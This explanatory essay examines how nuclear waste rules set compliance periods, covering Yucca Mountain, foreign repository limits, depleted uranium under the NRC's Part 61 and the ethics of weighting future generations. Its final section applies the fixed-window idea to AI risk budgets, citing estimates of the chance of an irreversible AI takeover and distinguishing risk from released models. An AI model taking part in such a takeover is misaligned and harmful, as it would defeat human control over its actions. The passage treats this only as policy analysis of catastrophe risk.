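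Yucca Mountain is still the country's designated repository by law. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April that DOE would probably need to work with Congress on the disposal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026). In August, Nevada's two senators reintroduced a bill to repeal the site's exclusive status and revoke the licensing case. Earlier versions date from 2018, 2019 and 2024, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. The application remains on file with no hearing date, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*.

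Reviving the Yucca Mountain project would no longer solve the whole problem, because the law caps the site at 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste and the country has accumulated more than 95,000 (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*).

Moving the repository to another state could also bring back the 10,000-year limit. The million-year standard applies only to Yucca Mountain, and EPA said it should not serve as a precedent. Unless EPA or Congress changes the rules, a repository for spent fuel in Utah or Tennessee would come under the general standard, Part 191, whose limits all expire after 10,000 years.

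## Where do other nuclear waste standards set their time limit?

Several countries require forecasts well beyond 10,000 years for spent fuel buried deep underground, and Germany and Switzerland apply a dose limit for a million years. American periods for waste near the surface are much shorter, from as little as 200 years for uranium mill residue to 10,000 years for depleted uranium under a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, although depleted uranium keeps getting more radioactive for more than a million years.

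### Seven national rules for deep repositories

The table gives the year of each text because regulators revise these rules. Sweden and the United Kingdom limit a person's yearly risk of serious harm instead of the dose, so the table's millirem figures for them are approximate conversions.

| Country | Period | Yearly limit | What happens at late times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2008) | About 100,000 years for spent fuel, then up to one million if the results are still useful | Risk of 1 in a million, about 1.4 mrem | No strict comparison with the limit; more weight on how the barriers perform |
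| Finland (2018) | At least several thousand years | 10 mrem | Caps on the release rate of each radionuclide, tied to natural radioactivity |
| Switzerland (2009, revised 2020) | One million years | 10 mrem for likely developments | Effects must not be much higher than natural radiation |
| Germany (2020) | One million years | 1 mrem for expected developments, 10 mrem for less likely ones | The limits stay the same throughout |
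| France (2008) | At least 10,000 years | 25 mrem | The same figure becomes a reference value, with more qualitative assessment |
| United Kingdom (2009) | No fixed period; the developer must justify one | Risk of 1 in a million, about 2 mrem, as a guidance level | Simple calculations and reasoned argument |
| Canada (2021) | No fixed period, but it must include the greatest projected impact | 30 mrem | Other indicators of safety alongside the dose |

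*The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards* (Clark, 2009), an EPA official's account of the Yucca Mountain rule, named Switzerland as the only country with a numerical limit that applied for as long as a million years. Under the Swiss guideline of the time, the radiation dose to any person from likely developments at a repository could "at no time" exceed 10 mrem a year.

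Germany also limits how much of the waste may get past the main barriers, to one part in 10,000 over the million years and one part in a billion in any single year. A repository that leaked at the full yearly rate would reach the million-year limit after 100,000 years, so the average leak over the whole period can be only a tenth of the yearly cap. Because the million-year limit is cumulative, Germany could loosen it just by shortening the period.

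Finland requires the operator to project doses for the first several thousand years, which means making assumptions about what people eat and where they get their water. After that, the operator only has to project how fast each radionuclide reaches the surface environment. The iodine-129 released in a year can add at most 100 million decays per second of activity, or about 0.003 curies. If several radionuclides escape, each uses up a share of the allowance, as in EPA's general standard.

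The Finnish caps address EPA's main worry about long forecasts, that nobody knows how people will live. The operator still has to forecast the metal, the rock and the water. The caps do rest on assumptions about people, because the regulator had to decide how much iodine was acceptable, but it made those assumptions once, when it wrote the rule. The operator may average releases over at most 1,000 years, so it can't offset a millennium of high releases with low releases over the rest of a million years. In that respect the caps are more like a dose limit than like EPA's table of curie limits.

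France and Sweden also require dose calculations for the distant future but apply the results less strictly. In France, a projected dose of 30 mrem would exceed the limit in year 5,000, but in year 50,000 the operator would have to explain it. Sweden makes a similar change around year 100,000, about the length of one ice-age cycle. These rules are weaker at late dates than Germany's, but they still give the regulator grounds to reject a repository. By contrast, EPA's 2001 rule only required DOE to publish the later doses.

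The British and Canadian approach sets no date, so a developer can't delay the dose until after a deadline. But the regulator has to judge whether the developer had a good reason to stop calculating, which can lead to the long argument that EPA avoided at Yucca Mountain by fixing a date.

All the yearly figures in the table are below the 100 mrem that EPA allows at Yucca Mountain after year 10,000. Part of the gap comes from differences in how doses are calculated. EPA's hypothetical person always lives above the most contaminated water, and DOE's mean dose includes unlikely events such as volcanoes, which Germany and Switzerland judge separately. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap between 1 mrem and 100.

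### Depleted uranium gets worse with age

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with a little uranium-235 and a trace of uranium-234. Enrichment plants concentrate the uranium-235 for reactor fuel, leaving depleted uranium. The United States has several hundred thousand metric tons of it. It is legally low-level waste, a category that also includes contaminated clothing and tools. Most low-level waste goes into shallow trenches.

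Fresh depleted uranium is only weakly radioactive because processing has removed most of what uranium-238 decays into. The main steps of the decay chain, with half-lives in years, are

uranium-238 (4.5 billion) → uranium-234 (245,000) → thorium-230 (75,000) → radium-226 (1,600) → radon gas.

Chemical purification takes out the thorium and radium. Enrichment also takes out most of the uranium-234, because it is even lighter than uranium-235. The chain then has to rebuild from the top, through two slow steps. Write A for the radioactivity of one member of the chain, P for that of the member before it, and *h* for the half-life of the first. Then

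yearly change in A = (0.693 ÷ *h*) × (P − A).

So each member's radioactivity approaches that of the one before it at a speed set by the member's own half-life. Radium matters most near the surface because it produces radon, which can seep up through the soil into the air people breathe. The table shows the equation's results for typical depleted uranium, in which the uranium-234 starts with 18% of the radioactivity of the uranium-238.

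| Years after purification | Radium-226, as a share of its eventual peak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 93% |
| 2 million | more than 99% |

The calculated peak comes after about 3.5 million years, but the curve is almost flat after two million. Total radioactivity rises less, to a little over four times its starting level, because the starting level already includes the uranium-238.

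Suppose radon from a disposal site would give a neighbor a hypothetical 300 mrem a year once the radium had peaked, and nothing else about the site changed. A neighbor would receive 0.1 mrem in year 1,000 and 4 mrem in year 10,000, so the site would easily pass a limit of 25 mrem with either compliance period. The dose would first exceed the limit around year 50,000.

A 1,000-year test would therefore correctly show that the site was almost free of radon during that period, but it would provide little evidence about the site's later safety. A 10,000-year test would at least show the dose rising steeply, to a level 40 times higher than in year 1,000, which should prompt a careful reader to check what happens after that.

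A real site would also change. Wind or water might strip away the soil cover and let more radon reach people, or a flood might spread the waste thinly over a large area. Uranium can also dissolve in ground water and reach a well long before the radium has built up. The highest dose could therefore come well before the highest radioactivity, and a million-year forecast for a shallow trench would depend heavily on what happens to the land surface.

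### How the NRC has tried to regulate it

The NRC's rules for low-level waste, known as Part 61, date from 1982 and specify no compliance period for protecting the public. The agency expected nearly all the waste to decay to safe levels fairly soon and didn't plan for large amounts of depleted uranium. States license all four operating sites and have set different periods. According to *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, a draft rule by NRC staff, one state required a 500-year forecast and another required a forecast to the peak dose, which in practice meant a million years. The first state had some reason for its choice, since its site took only the least hazardous class of waste and the groundwater there wasn't drinkable.

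The effort to fix this began in October 2005, during a licensing case for a Louisiana Energy Services enrichment plant. The commissioners who head the NRC told their staff to consider whether so much depleted uranium called for new rules. The American Nuclear Society (2026), a professional body, reported in August that none of the attempts since then had produced a final rule. The compliance period has changed along the way.

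| Version | Compliance period | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft, 2013 | 10,000 years | Further analysis |
| Published proposal, 2015 | 1,000 years | A looser goal of 500 mrem a year up to year 10,000, then further analysis |
| Staff draft, 2024 | 1,000 or 10,000 years, depending on the waste | Analysis aimed at understanding and reducing later doses |
| Published proposal, 2026 | 1,000 or 10,000 years, depending on the waste | Possibly more qualitative analysis |

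The NRC staff devoted a section of an early draft, apparently the one from 2013, to defending 10,000 years. The commissioners approved a proposal for publication in February 2014. It came out in March 2015 as NRC's *Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal* (2015), with a period of 1,000 years. According to the radium table above, that change lowered the level in the last year tested from 1.3% of the eventual peak to 0.03%.

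The NRC staff made large changes to the low-level waste rule after the public comments, and in 2017 the commissioners sent it back for more changes. In April 2022 the commissioners told the staff to make sure the compliance period was based on scientific data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff deliver draft LLW rule to commissioners*. The staff delivered the next version on May 29, 2024.

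Under that draft, a site gets the shorter period if it won't take significant quantities of long-lived waste, meaning an amount and concentration that could break the dose limits if it escaped. The draft gives 10 metric tons of depleted uranium as an example. If a site holds less than a significant quantity, the staff argue, the long-lived material can't cause an excessive dose whether it escapes in year 500 or year 50,000. Most of the other waste will have decayed, so a 1,000-year test should include the year with the highest dose.

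This is a sensible use of a short period, because the operator may stop at the cutoff only after showing that little harm can remain beyond it. The weak point is that demonstration. Under the draft, an operator can make it with a basic evaluation of its inventory, and the staff suggest that anyone who finds the evaluation getting complicated should use the longer period instead.

The case for 10,000 years at the other sites is less complete. The staff reject 1,000 years because it would miss the buildup of decay products. They also say depleted uranium takes "approximately 10,000 years or longer" to come within a factor of ten of its peak concentration. The calculation above gives about 60,000 years for radium. A 10,000-year period therefore avoids most of the problem with a 1,000-year test, but it still ends near the start of the rise in concentration.

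The staff knew this, and they called the 10,000-year limit a balance between differing views about very long forecasts. The 2024 draft sets no dose limit after 10,000 years, but it requires operators to reduce later doses as far as is reasonably achievable, which would let a regulator ask for deeper burial or a thicker cover. Utah, which licenses one of the four sites, already has a similar rule for large amounts of depleted uranium. It requires a test covering at least 10,000 years, followed by a qualitative assessment of the peak dose.

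Other countries mostly avoid the problem by limiting what goes into shallow sites. The NRC's staff found that almost every other country either forbids burying long-lived waste near the surface or restricts how much may go there. An operator can meet a cap on concentration without making a forecast, although the regulator must do some general modeling to set the cap.

### The proposal of July 2026

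Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026) reported that the published version keeps both compliance periods from the 2024 draft. Beyond year 10,000, sites with a lot of long-lived waste would need "additional, potentially more qualitative analyses". The protection these analyses provide would depend on how the NRC responded to a bad result, because a description of future erosion is harder to compare with a design requirement than a number is.

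The proposed rule would now also cover "Greater-Than-Class C" waste, which is too concentrated for ordinary low-level sites. Current rules send this waste to a deep repository unless the NRC approves an alternative. The proposal announced by the NRC (2026) includes both near-surface and deeper options. In the 2024 draft, the staff estimated that about 80% of this waste by volume might be suitable for burial near the surface. Some of the waste that would be eligible for the new options is long-lived, so the choice of compliance period now matters for more than depleted uranium.

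Few of the comments reviewed here object to the length of the compliance periods. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the proposed rule overall, objected to making an operator demonstrate that someone who accidentally digs into the waste "will not" receive more than 500 mrem a year at any time in the compliance period. The society argued that nobody can demonstrate this, because the result depends on simplified assumptions about future behavior. It suggested that the assessment instead project doses under stated assumptions and compare them with the limit.

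The society is right about the logic, because a regulator today can check the result of a calculation but not the dose received by someone who digs a hole 8,000 years from now. The new wording would leave the test almost the same. It would mostly make clear that passing is a judgment about present evidence, much as the phrase "reasonable expectation" does in EPA's general standard.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, also supported the rule in general, but its comments listed compliance periods among its concerns, along with waste acceptance criteria and the thresholds for radionuclide concentrations (McGuire, 2026). About 215 people joined the NRC's public meeting on the rule. *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (NRC, 2026) records questions about licensing, the role of states and the transuranic waste that might qualify, but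 none about how long the test should last.

Earlier rounds drew far more letters. The 2015 proposal drew about 2,400, of which about 2,300 were form letters. In 2019, a preliminary document on Greater-Than-Class C waste drew another 7,000 form letters and more than 70 individual submissions, in which the compliance period for long-lived waste was one of the specific concerns. The numbers may have been lower in 2026 because the NRC allowed only 45 days for comment. In 2015 it allowed 120 days and later reopened the comment period. In a letter about a related rule, a group of State attorneys general (2026) complained that the agency had refused every request for more time on four connected proposals, including this one.

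The agency is in a hurry because an executive order requires it to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months. As of early October 2026, no final low-level waste rule appears to have come out. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), lists its publication for December 15.

### Mill tailings and DOE's own waste

Uranium mills crush ore and extract the uranium, leaving a sandy residue called tailings. Unlike depleted uranium, tailings give off radon from the first day because they keep most of the ore's thorium-230 and radium-226.

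EPA's 1983 standard requires covers over uranium mill tailings to be designed to work for 1,000 years "to the extent reasonably achievable", and for at least 200 years in any case. It also limits the radon that escapes through the cover. EPA chose these periods for practical reasons. Tailings lie at the surface in enormous volumes and are usually covered with a thick layer of clay and rock. EPA thought engineers could often design such a layer to last 1,000 years but couldn't promise this at every site.

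The hazard lasts much longer than either figure. Radium has a fairly short half-life, but thorium-230 keeps producing more of it, and 99% of the thorium remains after 1,000 years. People living near the pile then will face almost the same material as people living there today. The period is a target for how long the cover should last.

DOE sets the rules for low-level waste that it buries at its own sites. Its 1999 manual requires a performance assessment showing that the public will receive no more than 25 mrem a year for 1,000 years after a site closes. DOE considers forecasts for shallow sites beyond that point too uncertain to determine whether a site complies, which is similar to EPA's reason for its old Yucca Mountain limit. DOE's guidance still encourages analysts to extend their forecasts toward the peak dose to understand how the site behaves.

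Uncertainty is a better argument for a time limit on a shallow trench than it was for Yucca Mountain, because a trench a few meters deep is exposed to erosion, floods, plant roots and digging, which all depend on climate and people. But if no one can predict how a site will behave after year 1,000, that is also a reason not to bury waste there that will be dangerous in year 50,000. Most other countries have drawn that conclusion, at least in part.

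### What explains the differences?

How long a waste stays hazardous explains little about the length of its compliance period. If regulators matched the period to the duration of the hazard, depleted uranium and mill tailings would have some of the longest periods.

Depth explains more of the variation in time limits. Regulators ask for the longest forecasts where they are confident the rock will stay the same, and the million-year rules all apply to deep repositories. But EPA's general standard, which predates the choice of a site, stops at 10,000 years even for deep repositories, and the binding French limit may too.

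The standards also seem to depend on how expensive it would be to reject a disposal option, although regulators rarely give this as the main reason. Tailings already lie in huge piles, and moving them deep underground would be extremely expensive. A strict limit at the date of the peak might leave the owners of depleted uranium with nowhere cheap to put it. In both cases, the American rules require roughly what a shallow site can be shown to achieve. Germany could be strict because it wrote its million-year limits while it was still looking for a site, so if one site fails, the waste can still go to another.

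## Is weaker protection for people in the far future defensible?

A weaker rule for the far future is defensible if the reason is doubt about whether the harm will happen, but much harder to defend if the reason is that people matter less because they live later. Regulators seldom say which reason they have, and the dispute over EPA's limit of 100 mrem a year after year 10,000 is largely about that distinction.

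### Time limits as weights

Every rule about future harm gives each year a weight, whether or not anyone wrote the weight down. Let p(t) be the probability that some harm occurs in year *t*, N(t) the number of deaths if it does, and w(t) the weight placed on a death in that year. The harm that counts is then

w(1) × p(1) × N(1) + w(2) × p(2) × N(2) + …

Doubt about the forecast belongs in p. The view that later deaths matter less belongs in w.

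Equal weighting gives every year a weight *w* of 1. A 10,000-year compliance period sets *w* at 1 through year 10,000 and at 0 after that. Economists often use a constant discount rate *r* instead, which shrinks the weight by the same percentage every year, so that in year *t* it is 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

| Weight on one death | Year 100 | Year 500 | Year 9,999 | Year 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
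| Cut-off at 10,000 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 0.05 | 0.0000004 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death 500 years from now counts as about four ten-millionths of a death today. The 1,000 deaths that EPA's general standard allowed over 10,000 years would count as about three if one occurred every decade. A regulator who discounted at that rate would hardly care whether the compliance period lasted 500 years or a million. The 10,000-year period gives people in year 9,000 far more weight than a 3% rate would, so it can't be a rough version of ordinary discounting.

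A cut-off is peculiar because protection changes abruptly. A woman could live her whole life inside the compliance period and her granddaughter could live outside it, both relying on the same well, contaminated by the same leak. EPA's 2005 proposal still had such a step, with the dose limit rising from 15 mrem to 350 at year 10,000. Navin Nayak of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group called it "a sheer cliff" in testimony included in EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008).

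Weights can also be applied to a dose limit, which depends only on the worst year. Suppose a repository passes if w(t) × D(t), the weight times the dose in year t, never exceeds 15 mrem. A weight of 0.15 after year 10,000 then gives a limit of 100 mrem for those years. In effect, the 2008 rule counts a millirem in year 20,000 as 15% of a millirem in year 5,000. EPA would reject that description, because the agency attributed the difference in limits to uncertainty.

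### The case for equal protection

The nine international principles for nuclear waste that the IAEA published in 1995 favor equal protection. Under the fourth, the waste's predicted effects on the health of future generations should be no greater than the levels people accept today. Under the fifth, the waste should not impose undue burdens on those generations. More than 30 countries, including the United States, later ratified a convention with similar wording, as EPA acknowledged. EPA itself wrote in its 2001 rule that "we should not knowingly impose burdens on future generations" that we wouldn't accept ourselves.

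The convention is less strict than the IAEA's principle. Under it, countries must "strive to avoid" greater impacts on later generations, and only "reasonably predictable" ones. The Academy's committee wrote that a single limit for all generations would satisfy the principle of fairness between them, but it left society to choose between this and "some other expression" of the principle.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) that a difference in timing has no moral importance in itself, and later made the same case with the economist Tyler Cowen in "Against the Social Discount Rate". Parfit accepted that people have good reasons to care less about some distant effects, but held that each reason concerns something only roughly correlated with distance in time. Distant effects may be less likely, for example, or may fall on richer people. He advised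 counting each of these factors directly instead of applying a discount for time. He pointed out that nobody proposes to discount harm by a fixed percentage per yard, even though strangers tend to live farther away than family.

He used escaped radiation as an example. At a discount rate of 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compounding gives closer to 300 million, which is no easier to accept.) Someone who expects doctors to have found a remedy by then has a reason to forecast far fewer deaths from a leak, but no reason to care less about any deaths that do occur.

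Because money earns interest, compensating a child born with a deformity in 20 years requires setting aside much less today than compensating one born next year. But this saving matters only if somebody will actually pay, as Parfit stressed. The Yucca Mountain standard sets up no fund for people whom a permitted dose harms in year 100,000, so the saving is no reason to discount the harm to them.

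Parfit took special relationships more seriously, since most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. But he thought this preference should level off after some number of generations, and year 10,000 is about 400 generations away. He also thought it plausible that the preference doesn't apply to grave harms. If fallout from a nuclear test would kill several people, a government couldn't justify moving the test to the Indian Ocean by saying that the victims would then be foreigners.

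Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree we should not discount for time alone, but suggests that they may have neglected reasons of this personal kind. His subject is public investment that people pay for by consuming less now. A community's right to favor its own members may well limit how much it has to save for strangers, but it does much less to justify letting waste leak into their water.

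The ethicist Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that the two limits in EPA's 2005 proposal for Yucca Mountain implied that "we merit more protection than our descendants", even though we get the electricity. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, quoted her in its comments to EPA. Her point is sound, but it applies well before year 10,000. People in year 5,000 won't get electricity from today's reactors either, so the argument supports a strict limit from the first centuries onward. Later generations may inherit some benefit from an economy that ran partly on nuclear power, but the people living above the contaminated water won't especially benefit.

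### The case for putting nearer people first

In 1997 the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which Congress chartered to advise the government, proposed four principles for decisions that affect later generations. It wrote them for DOE's cleanup of contaminated sites but thought they would apply more widely. EPA summarized them as follows.

- Trustee: every generation must protect the interests of later ones.
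- Sustainability: no generation should deprive later ones of the chance of a comparable quality of life.
- Chain of obligation: a generation's first duty is to the living and those who come next, and near, concrete hazards take priority over distant, hypothetical ones.
- Precaution: nobody should risk irreversible or catastrophic harm without a countervailing need.

The Nuclear Energy Institute told EPA that a million-year standard broke the chain of obligation because it made solving today's waste problem depend on a speculative calculation. Richard Denning and Christopher Orton, two other commenters, warned that proving compliance with an overly strict standard would delay the repository. They said waste would then stay longer in less safe storage, and nuclear power would be slower to replace fossil fuels. DOE added that a limit could be so low that no repository would pass, which would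 leave the waste to later generations.

The conflict these comments describe could arise. Many people believe no generation has to make unlimited sacrifices for later ones, and Parfit considered this view reasonable. But it applies only where equal protection would require a great sacrifice from the living. If the same spending could prevent either a small disaster soon or a larger one later, a limit on sacrifice is no reason to prevent the smaller one instead.

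Nevada objected that EPA had never identified what the living would lose under a 15 mrem limit. EPA replied that it hadn't tried to. It said that Congress had chosen burial as national policy, so Congress should weigh the dangers of leaving the waste where it is, and EPA's job was only to set a health standard for the site. This position was probably correct as law, but it gave up the best argument in NAPA's principles for a weaker limit, which depends on showing that a stricter one would harm people in the nearer term.

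DOE's own forecast also made the conflict look small. By 2008 DOE projected that the mean dose would never exceed about 2 mrem a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008). A repository like that would meet a 15 mrem limit for the whole million years. When EPA proposed 350 mrem in 2005, a 15 mrem limit looked like a threat to the project because DOE's 2001 assessment had projected a peak far above it. DOE warned that its new estimate could change if someone successfully challenged its assumptions during licensing.

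NAPA's wording also conflates how far off a hazard is with how uncertain it is. A crash on the way to the repository is a near-term hazard that may never happen, while EPA described corrosion of the containers, a distant hazard, as certain. Comparing the expected deaths would show which hazard deserves more attention, and the date would matter only to the extent that it affects the estimate.

NAPA also relied on a "rolling present", in which each generation gives the next the knowledge and resources to revisit earlier decisions. Patricia Fleming, a professor who wrote a paper on the ethics of the 2005 proposal for Nevada, argued that EPA had provided no such opportunity. She suggested reviewing the nuclear waste laws regularly, perhaps every 20 years. EPA answered that it could still amend the standard, and that the waste must stay retrievable, probably for several generations. Those measures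 help with mistakes that people notice before the repository closes, but do little for someone who receives a dose in year 200,000.

### Do duties shrink as foresight fails?

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (KASAM), an independent adviser to Sweden's government, offered a different argument in reports of 1998 and 2004. People can't know what distant generations will need, so in the council's view moral responsibility "diminishes on a sliding scale over the course of time". The council thought the living can try to secure an equal quality of life for people over about the next 150 years, and basic needs for people up to about year 300. After that, the living have only a minimal duty to avoid jeopardizing people's possibilities for life. EPA cited the sliding scale when it proposed the 350 mrem limit.

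At a public hearing, Craig Walton of the Nevada Center for Public Ethics replied that nobody thinks a murder 20,000 years from now would be only 41% wrong. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks harm matters less because it comes later. But the council was mainly making a point about what people are able to do, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It compared people in the 16th century, who could hardly have guessed what we would need, with people in the 19th, who it thought had a greater responsibility because they had a better chance of guessing.

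Not knowing the future limits some duties much more than others. We would have to know how people in the year 100,000 will live to provide them with housing or schools, but to avoid contaminating their water, we only need to know that they will drink it and that radiation can cause cancer. The council similarly suggested that we have far less power to help the distant future than to harm it. It also concluded that a repository has to protect people for hundreds of thousands of years, in passages that Nevada quoted to EPA.

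Even so, the minimal duty might permit a dose of 100 mrem, depending on whether a modest extra risk of cancer counts as jeopardizing someone's life. Fleming thought the 2005 proposal did jeopardize future people's possibilities for life, and EPA called that conclusion unreasonable. EPA had a point, because by its own risk estimates, 350 mrem a year for 70 years carries about a 1 in 70 chance of fatal cancer, which is serious but would leave most lives much as they were. But hardly anyone would accept that risk for people who live near a waste site today, so a duty that allows it protects later people less than present people expect to be protected.

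Fleming also separated the duty to protect all generations equally from the ability to do so. She asked whether we would accept that duty if we were able to fulfill it. If we would, inability excuses us only from the protection we cannot provide.

### Does uncertainty justify the 100 mrem limit?

EPA denied that it was abandoning fairness between generations. It argued that a forecast for year 500,000 is a different kind of evidence from a forecast for year 5,000, so the same dose limit at both dates wouldn't provide the same protection. It said it could not tell whether a limit of 100 mrem in the later period protected people more or less than a limit of 15 mrem in the earlier one.

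EPA found some support in international guidance. In a 2006 document, the IAEA accepted that calculated doses may exceed the usual limit in the very far future. The ICRP had written in 2000 that making some allowance for this was not "a reduction in the protection of future generations". EPA reasoned that if a regulator may accept a late dose above the first limit, it may also set a higher limit for late doses.

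The IAEA document starts from a limit of no more than 30 mrem a year for a single facility and says regulators needn't automatically reject a repository whose forecast goes over. The regulator would still want to know why. Under a fixed limit of 100 mrem, by contrast, DOE could project 90 without having to explain why.

A more basic problem is that the compliance test already allows for doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that every simulation of one repository gives the person at the well 50 mrem in year 5,000. For another repository, half the simulations give no dose in year 200,000 and half give 100 mrem. The mean is 50 mrem in both cases, yet the first repository fails and the second passes because the later limit is higher. Averaging already accounts for the chance that there will be no later dose. Raising the limit as well has the same effect as giving the later person less weight.

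No simulation can account for every uncertainty, and its basic model of the site may be wrong. But such an error could make the real dose higher or lower than forecast, so it is not in itself a reason to raise the limit. If 15 mrem is too fine a distinction for forecasts of the far future, as EPA argued, it will also be hard to distinguish 100 mrem from 150 with the same models. This imprecision is a reason to be careful with any limit, and it doesn't favor a particular number.

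Doubt about the forecasts does support a higher limit if they are likely to be too high, which was Robert Fri's concern. By year 200,000, people may have left the valley or learned to cure cancer, and the rule requires DOE to ignore both possibilities. If there is only a 15% chance that someone will still be drinking the water and still be vulnerable to cancer, a dose of 100 mrem would cause no more expected harm than 15 mrem would if both were certain. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting on broadly similar grounds, as a way to allow for outcomes that a model leaves out.

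This is a better defense of the 100 mrem limit than the one EPA relied on, but it has two weaknesses. The changes it depends on could come within a few centuries, so it would justify a looser limit in year 1,000 as well and doesn't explain why the limit should rise at year 10,000. Also, the possibility that the valley will be empty lowers only the expected number of deaths. A dose limit is meant to cap the risk to each person, and that possibility doesn't reduce the risk to someone who does live there in year 200,000.

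It would also be a mistake to turn this chance into a constant discount rate, because nobody knows that the chance that people are still there and still vulnerable falls by the same percentage every year. If it did, and reached 15% in year 10,000, it would be less than 1 in 100 million by year 100,000, and hardly any protection would be worth paying for at the time of the peak. But if we think there is even a 1 in 10 chance that people will live there indefinitely, harm in year 100,000 keeps at least a tenth of its weight.

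According to the Congressional Research Service, the critics focused on the lifetime risk at 100 mrem a year, about 4 in 1,000, which they said no regulator would accept today. EPA normally tries to keep a person's added lifetime risk of cancer between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, so the risk at 100 mrem a year is about 40 times the top of that range. EPA answered that its usual policy wasn't reasonable for periods beyond 10,000 years.

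But by the same calculation, the earlier limit of 15 mrem a year carries a lifetime risk of about 6 in 10,000, which is also above EPA's usual range. The critics' figures therefore show that both limits are loose by EPA's ordinary policy. The unfairness between generations comes from the gap between the limits, which lets the later dose be nearly seven times as high.

Nevada pointed out that the looser limit could also hurt people in the first 10,000 years. Suppose the NRC grants a license because DOE projects a peak of 90 mrem in year 50,000, and the containers then fail early. People in year 8,000 could receive a dose that the standard was meant to prevent. EPA replied that the NRC was responsible for judging whether DOE's forecast was sound. The NRC would have to judge any forecast, but a lower limit on the peak would also reduce the harm if the forecast got the date wrong.

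EPA could have kept the 15 mrem limit for the whole million years and dealt with its doubts by lowering the burden of proof. It was already willing to let the NRC demand less confidence in the later forecasts. EPA didn't want a "soft target" that a repository could exceed "for unspecified reasons and by unspecified amounts", which is a fair objection to some of the foreign rules. But a 15 mrem limit would still be firm with a lower burden of proof. DOE would have had to project a mean dose below it at every date, and doubt about the forecasts would not have allowed a higher projected dose for people who live later.

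## What does a fixed window leave out of an AI risk budget?

A fixed window leaves out harm that occurs after it closes, even when people's actions during the window caused that harm. For AI, as for nuclear waste, this can make the more dangerous of two plans look safer. The problem is still mostly hypothetical for AI, because no government or AI company appears to have adopted an AI risk budget. AI companies' published safety policies mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do, and don't put a number on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe.

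An AI risk budget caps the total chance that AI development will cause a catastrophe over a stated period, called the budget's window. The closest parallel in waste regulation is EPA's goal of at most 1,000 deaths in 10,000 years. But a catastrophe such as human extinction can happen only once, so an AI budget has to cap a probability instead of a number of deaths.

In continual risk monitoring, "risk budget" also means a limit that applies at every moment rather than over a number of years. *CENTRY* (2026) divides this budget among an AI system's data, hardware and model, and checks continuously that their combined risk stays under a cap.

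### How the yearly risks add up

Write p(t) for the chance of a catastrophe in year *t*, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p(t), and getting through the window means getting through every year in it. So the chance of at least one catastrophe over T years is

1 − Π(1 − p(t)) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T)),

where Π is the sign for multiplying all the yearly terms together. A plan stays within a 1% budget if the result is no more than 1%.

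When the yearly chances are small, adding them gives almost the same answer as the formula. Five years at 0.2% come to 1% by addition and 0.996% by the formula. Addition fails for larger risks, since ten years at 20% would add up to an impossible 200%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of proposals to slow AI development, uses a continuous version of the same formula, in which the monthly hazards add up to a total H and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12 over a year, and a chance of about 11%.

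Finding values for p(t) is the hard part, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate them from. They have to come from people's judgment, and published judgments cover very different periods. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, gives an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month "takeoff", the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses that figure in its model and also tries 25%, a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

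Spread evenly over their periods, the 75% comes to about 60% a year and the 25% to about 0.4% a year. Some of the gap arises because the 75% is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, while the 25% also covers futures without one. Anyone comparing either number with a budget must first settle the period and the assumptions.

### Risk from old decisions and from new ones

Suppose a company publishes a model in year 3 of a ten-year window, and a terrorist uses it to cause a catastrophe in year 14. The chance of that is post-window risk, because the harm comes after the window closes but results from an act inside it. If a company instead trains and releases a dangerous new model in year 14, people alive then can still forbid the release, so its risk belongs in whatever budget applies to their decisions.

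Only post-window risk resembles buried waste. A person at the well in year 15,000 has no say in what DOE buried, and people in year 14 can't reverse a publication from year 3. Those people may be able to defend themselves against it, just as the person at the well could drink bottled water, but the burden of doing so falls on them.

We can tell the two apart by imagining that everyone stopped making dangerous new decisions on the day the window closed. Post-window risk is any remaining chance of catastrophe that acts inside the window added.

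Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain ability in the world, and it builds up every month the model is there. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. After the window closes, further step hazard always requires a new decision, but further state hazard requires one only if somebody can still switch the model off. A company that runs a model only in its own data centers decides each month whether to continue. Once outsiders have copies, the hazard continues whatever the company decides.

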